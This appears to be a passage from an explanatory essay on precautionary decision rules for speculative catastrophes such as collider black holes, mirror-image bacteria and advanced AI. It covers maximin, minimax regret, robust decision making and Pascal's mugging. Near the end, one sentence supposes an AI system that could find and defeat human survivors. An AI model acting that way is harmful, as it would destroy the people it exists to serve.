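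RHIC had been running for five years when two researchers, one of them Bostrom, found a flaw in its safety study. The study had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. So a flawed safety argument does not mean that the danger is real.

The formula's result depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. For Europe's Large Hadron Collider, they calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a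 physicist at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, objected that he could apply the same chance of error to everything. Ord answered that their argument applies only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Physicists gave several reasons why black holes made in the collider would be harmless. They should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already have been seen in those made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would long ago have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist.

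The formula affects larger estimates differently. If an argument gives a 10% risk and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk is still about 10%. But if the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, the overall risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Estimates for AI are closer to the second case, so doubt about the argument makes them less certain but not necessarily higher.

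### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. One of them, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between an option where you either get $100 or get shot, and another where you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option looks sensible.

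Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurdly cautious. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term effect that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would reject it. Gardiner therefore limits the rule, using conditions he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

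- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Sunstein objects that these conditions make the maximin rule almost trivial, since anyone would give up something they hardly value to avoid a catastrophe. Real precautions mean giving up things people value. Eliminating the worst outcomes from AI, for example, would mean losing large gains in health and wealth. He would use maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the precaution does not cause very large losses. A society that applied maximin to every unquantifiable hazard could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely.

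By these standards, mirror-image bacteria are a good case for maximin because people would lose very little by never making them. AI is a poor case because its possible benefits are enormous. But such judgements can change. Sunstein notes that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look out of date.

Minimax regret takes some account of lost benefits. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

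The two rules can lead to different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that a chemical might save. The chemical harms land animals, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake is a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. With the chemical, the worst possible loss is 17, because the lake may die anyway. Without it, the worst possible loss is 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could mean a regret of 7, if the chemical would have worked, while using it could mean a regret of at most 5, so minimax regret favours the chemical.

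Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution.

### Prepare or wait?

Suppose a government can prepare for a speculative threat or wait. Preparing causes a loss of 1 but reduces the harm of an early arrival from 100 to 40. If the threat comes late or never, waiting causes no loss. The third column of losses adds a possibility the government had not considered, in which preparing itself causes a loss of 100.

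| | Late or never | Early | Preparing backfires | Worst loss, without backfire | Worst loss, with backfire | Largest regret, without backfire | Largest regret, with backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 41 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 59 |

Without the backfire, maximin and minimax regret both favour preparing. Minimising expected loss also favours preparing if the chance of early arrival, p, is above 1 in 60, because preparing loses 1 + 40p on average and waiting loses 100p. A government that waits is acting as if the chance is lower than that, whether or not it states a number.

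Adding the backfire makes the worst losses equal, so maximin no longer favours either option, and minimax regret switches to favouring waiting. These results are the same whether the backfire is fairly likely or has a one-in-a-billion chance. If someone then adds a possibility in which waiting loses 200 and preparing loses 41, both rules favour preparing again.

Treating every listed possibility as equally likely does not solve this, because the better choice depends on which possibilities are listed. With the original two, preparing loses 21 on average and waiting loses 50. With the backfire included, preparing loses about 47 and waiting about 33.

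Expected loss depends on the list too, but an unlikely addition has little effect. If the chance of the backfire is 1 in 1,000, preparing is still better when the chance of early arrival is above about 1 in 55. If the chance of the backfire is 1 in 100, that threshold rises to about 1 in 30.

Rules that avoid probabilities depend heavily on which possibilities people list. Hopster reports that writers on precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy, which helps limit the list. But deciding what is realistic is partly a judgement about likelihood, so rules that apply this test still use rough probabilities.

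Measures against an existential threat can backfire in practice. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and that the threat of extinction could justify almost anything. The danger of nuclear war helped give American presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and led to unprecedented secrecy. Bostrom described worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, as something that might be needed if a technology appeared that could destroy civilization. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator could use the idea. The race to build the atomic bomb also backfired.

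### Robust decision making

Planners can look for a better option instead of choosing between fixed ones. Analysts at RAND began developing robust decision making, which takes this approach, in the early 1990s, when Lempert was working on climate change and Popper on Eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that starts with a plan and uses computers to test it in many plausible futures, whereas traditional planners predict the future and then choose the best action for it. The analysts look for conditions that make the plan fail, change the plan to cope with them and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

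One application was the management of the Colorado River, where nobody knows how much water will flow or how much people will need. Lempert (2016) reports that analysts tested strategies in 24,000 possible futures and scored the results on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation. Many of the strategies were adaptive, meaning they planned how managers would respond to what they observed.

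In the table, this approach might lead the government to add an exit clause to its preparations. Suppose the clause raises the loss to 3 if the threat is late or never comes and to 50 if it comes early, but reduces the loss from a backfire to 10. The worst loss is then 50 and the largest regret is 10, so preparing with the clause is better than preparing without it or waiting under both rules. But it does not always have the lowest expected loss. If early arrival has a 10% chance and a backfire 1%, the expected loss is about 6 for preparing without the clause, about 8 for preparing with it and 10 for waiting.

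Robust decision making can still test a plan only against the futures that analysts have thought to list. River managers already use a simulation to plan water supplies, but nobody has a comparable model of a world with superintelligent AI. The method is likely to be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether an electricity network or a public health service would cope with several kinds of shock.

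### Pascal's mugging

If people should not ignore small probabilities, it may seem that they must take every imaginable catastrophe seriously. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a man who stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal, claims to be a wizard and offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal decides by multiplying probability by value, the man can always promise enough days to make paying seem worthwhile.

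Some arguments about extinction have the same structure. Bostrom suggested that if there is even a 1% chance that the future will contain 10^54 lives, then reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people. Anyone who accepts this could neglect almost every present problem for a project with almost no chance of success.

It is hard to find a principled threshold below which a chance is too small to count. Phillips-Robins points out that a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than a certainty of saving one. If we keep lowering the chance slightly and greatly increasing the number of lives, each step can look like an improvement. We eventually reach a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, and must either prefer it to saving one life for certain or reject one of the steps that led there.

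One practical answer is to believe larger promises less. If the wizard promises ten times as many days and this makes his promise one-twentieth as likely to be true, the expected value of paying him falls by half. Some statistical models produce this result when a claim is both extreme and poorly supported. Phillips-Robins recommends that officials also require a plausible argument in words for any policy that depends on tiny probabilities of enormous effects.

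Defenders of work on AI risk often reply that the probability of the risk is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp consider this an evasion because it relies on the estimates they distrust and doesn't say what to do about less likely threats. The reply also leaves out the chance that a particular action will help. Even if a threat has a 5% chance of happening, a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing it could be worth its cost only if the future had astronomical value.

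The argument for guarding against a speculative threat avoids Pascal's mugging more convincingly if the precautions are worthwhile for people already alive. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on AI safety, for example, does not depend on trillions of future lives.

Acting also requires some reason to think it is more likely to help than to harm. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, biologists have a plausible mechanism for how mirror-image bacteria could cause a catastrophe, and they can test parts of it.

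### Measures that help whatever the date

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

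Some policies pass both tests because they serve more than one purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of measures against climate change that also solve local environmental problems. Protection against pandemics is similar. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The exercises exposed gaps in the government's capabilities, and closing some of them would also help against a natural virus, whether the next pandemic comes in 2027 or 2045.

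Other recent proposals apply the same thinking to national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win a race to advanced AI or to slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy.

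Such measures are a good place to start, but they may be too weak. Suppose the government in the table could instead choose a measure that brings a net gain of 1 if the threat is late or never comes, but reduces the loss from early arrival only from 100 to 95. Ignoring the possibility of a backfire, this measure is better than preparing if the chance of early arrival is below 1 in 28, and worse if it is above. The government can do both if it can afford to. Otherwise, it needs a rough probability of early arrival to choose between them.

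Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible rules out most expensive precautions, including some that would be worthwhile if the risk were high. Keeping options open also has limits, because some options disappear while people wait. For example, a government may be unable to pause AI development after a dangerous system has spread.

General resilience also works better against some threats than others. Stored food would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, whenever it happened. It would do little against an AI system that could find and defeat the survivors. The most useful measure against mirror-image bacteria is never to make them, which is specific to that threat.
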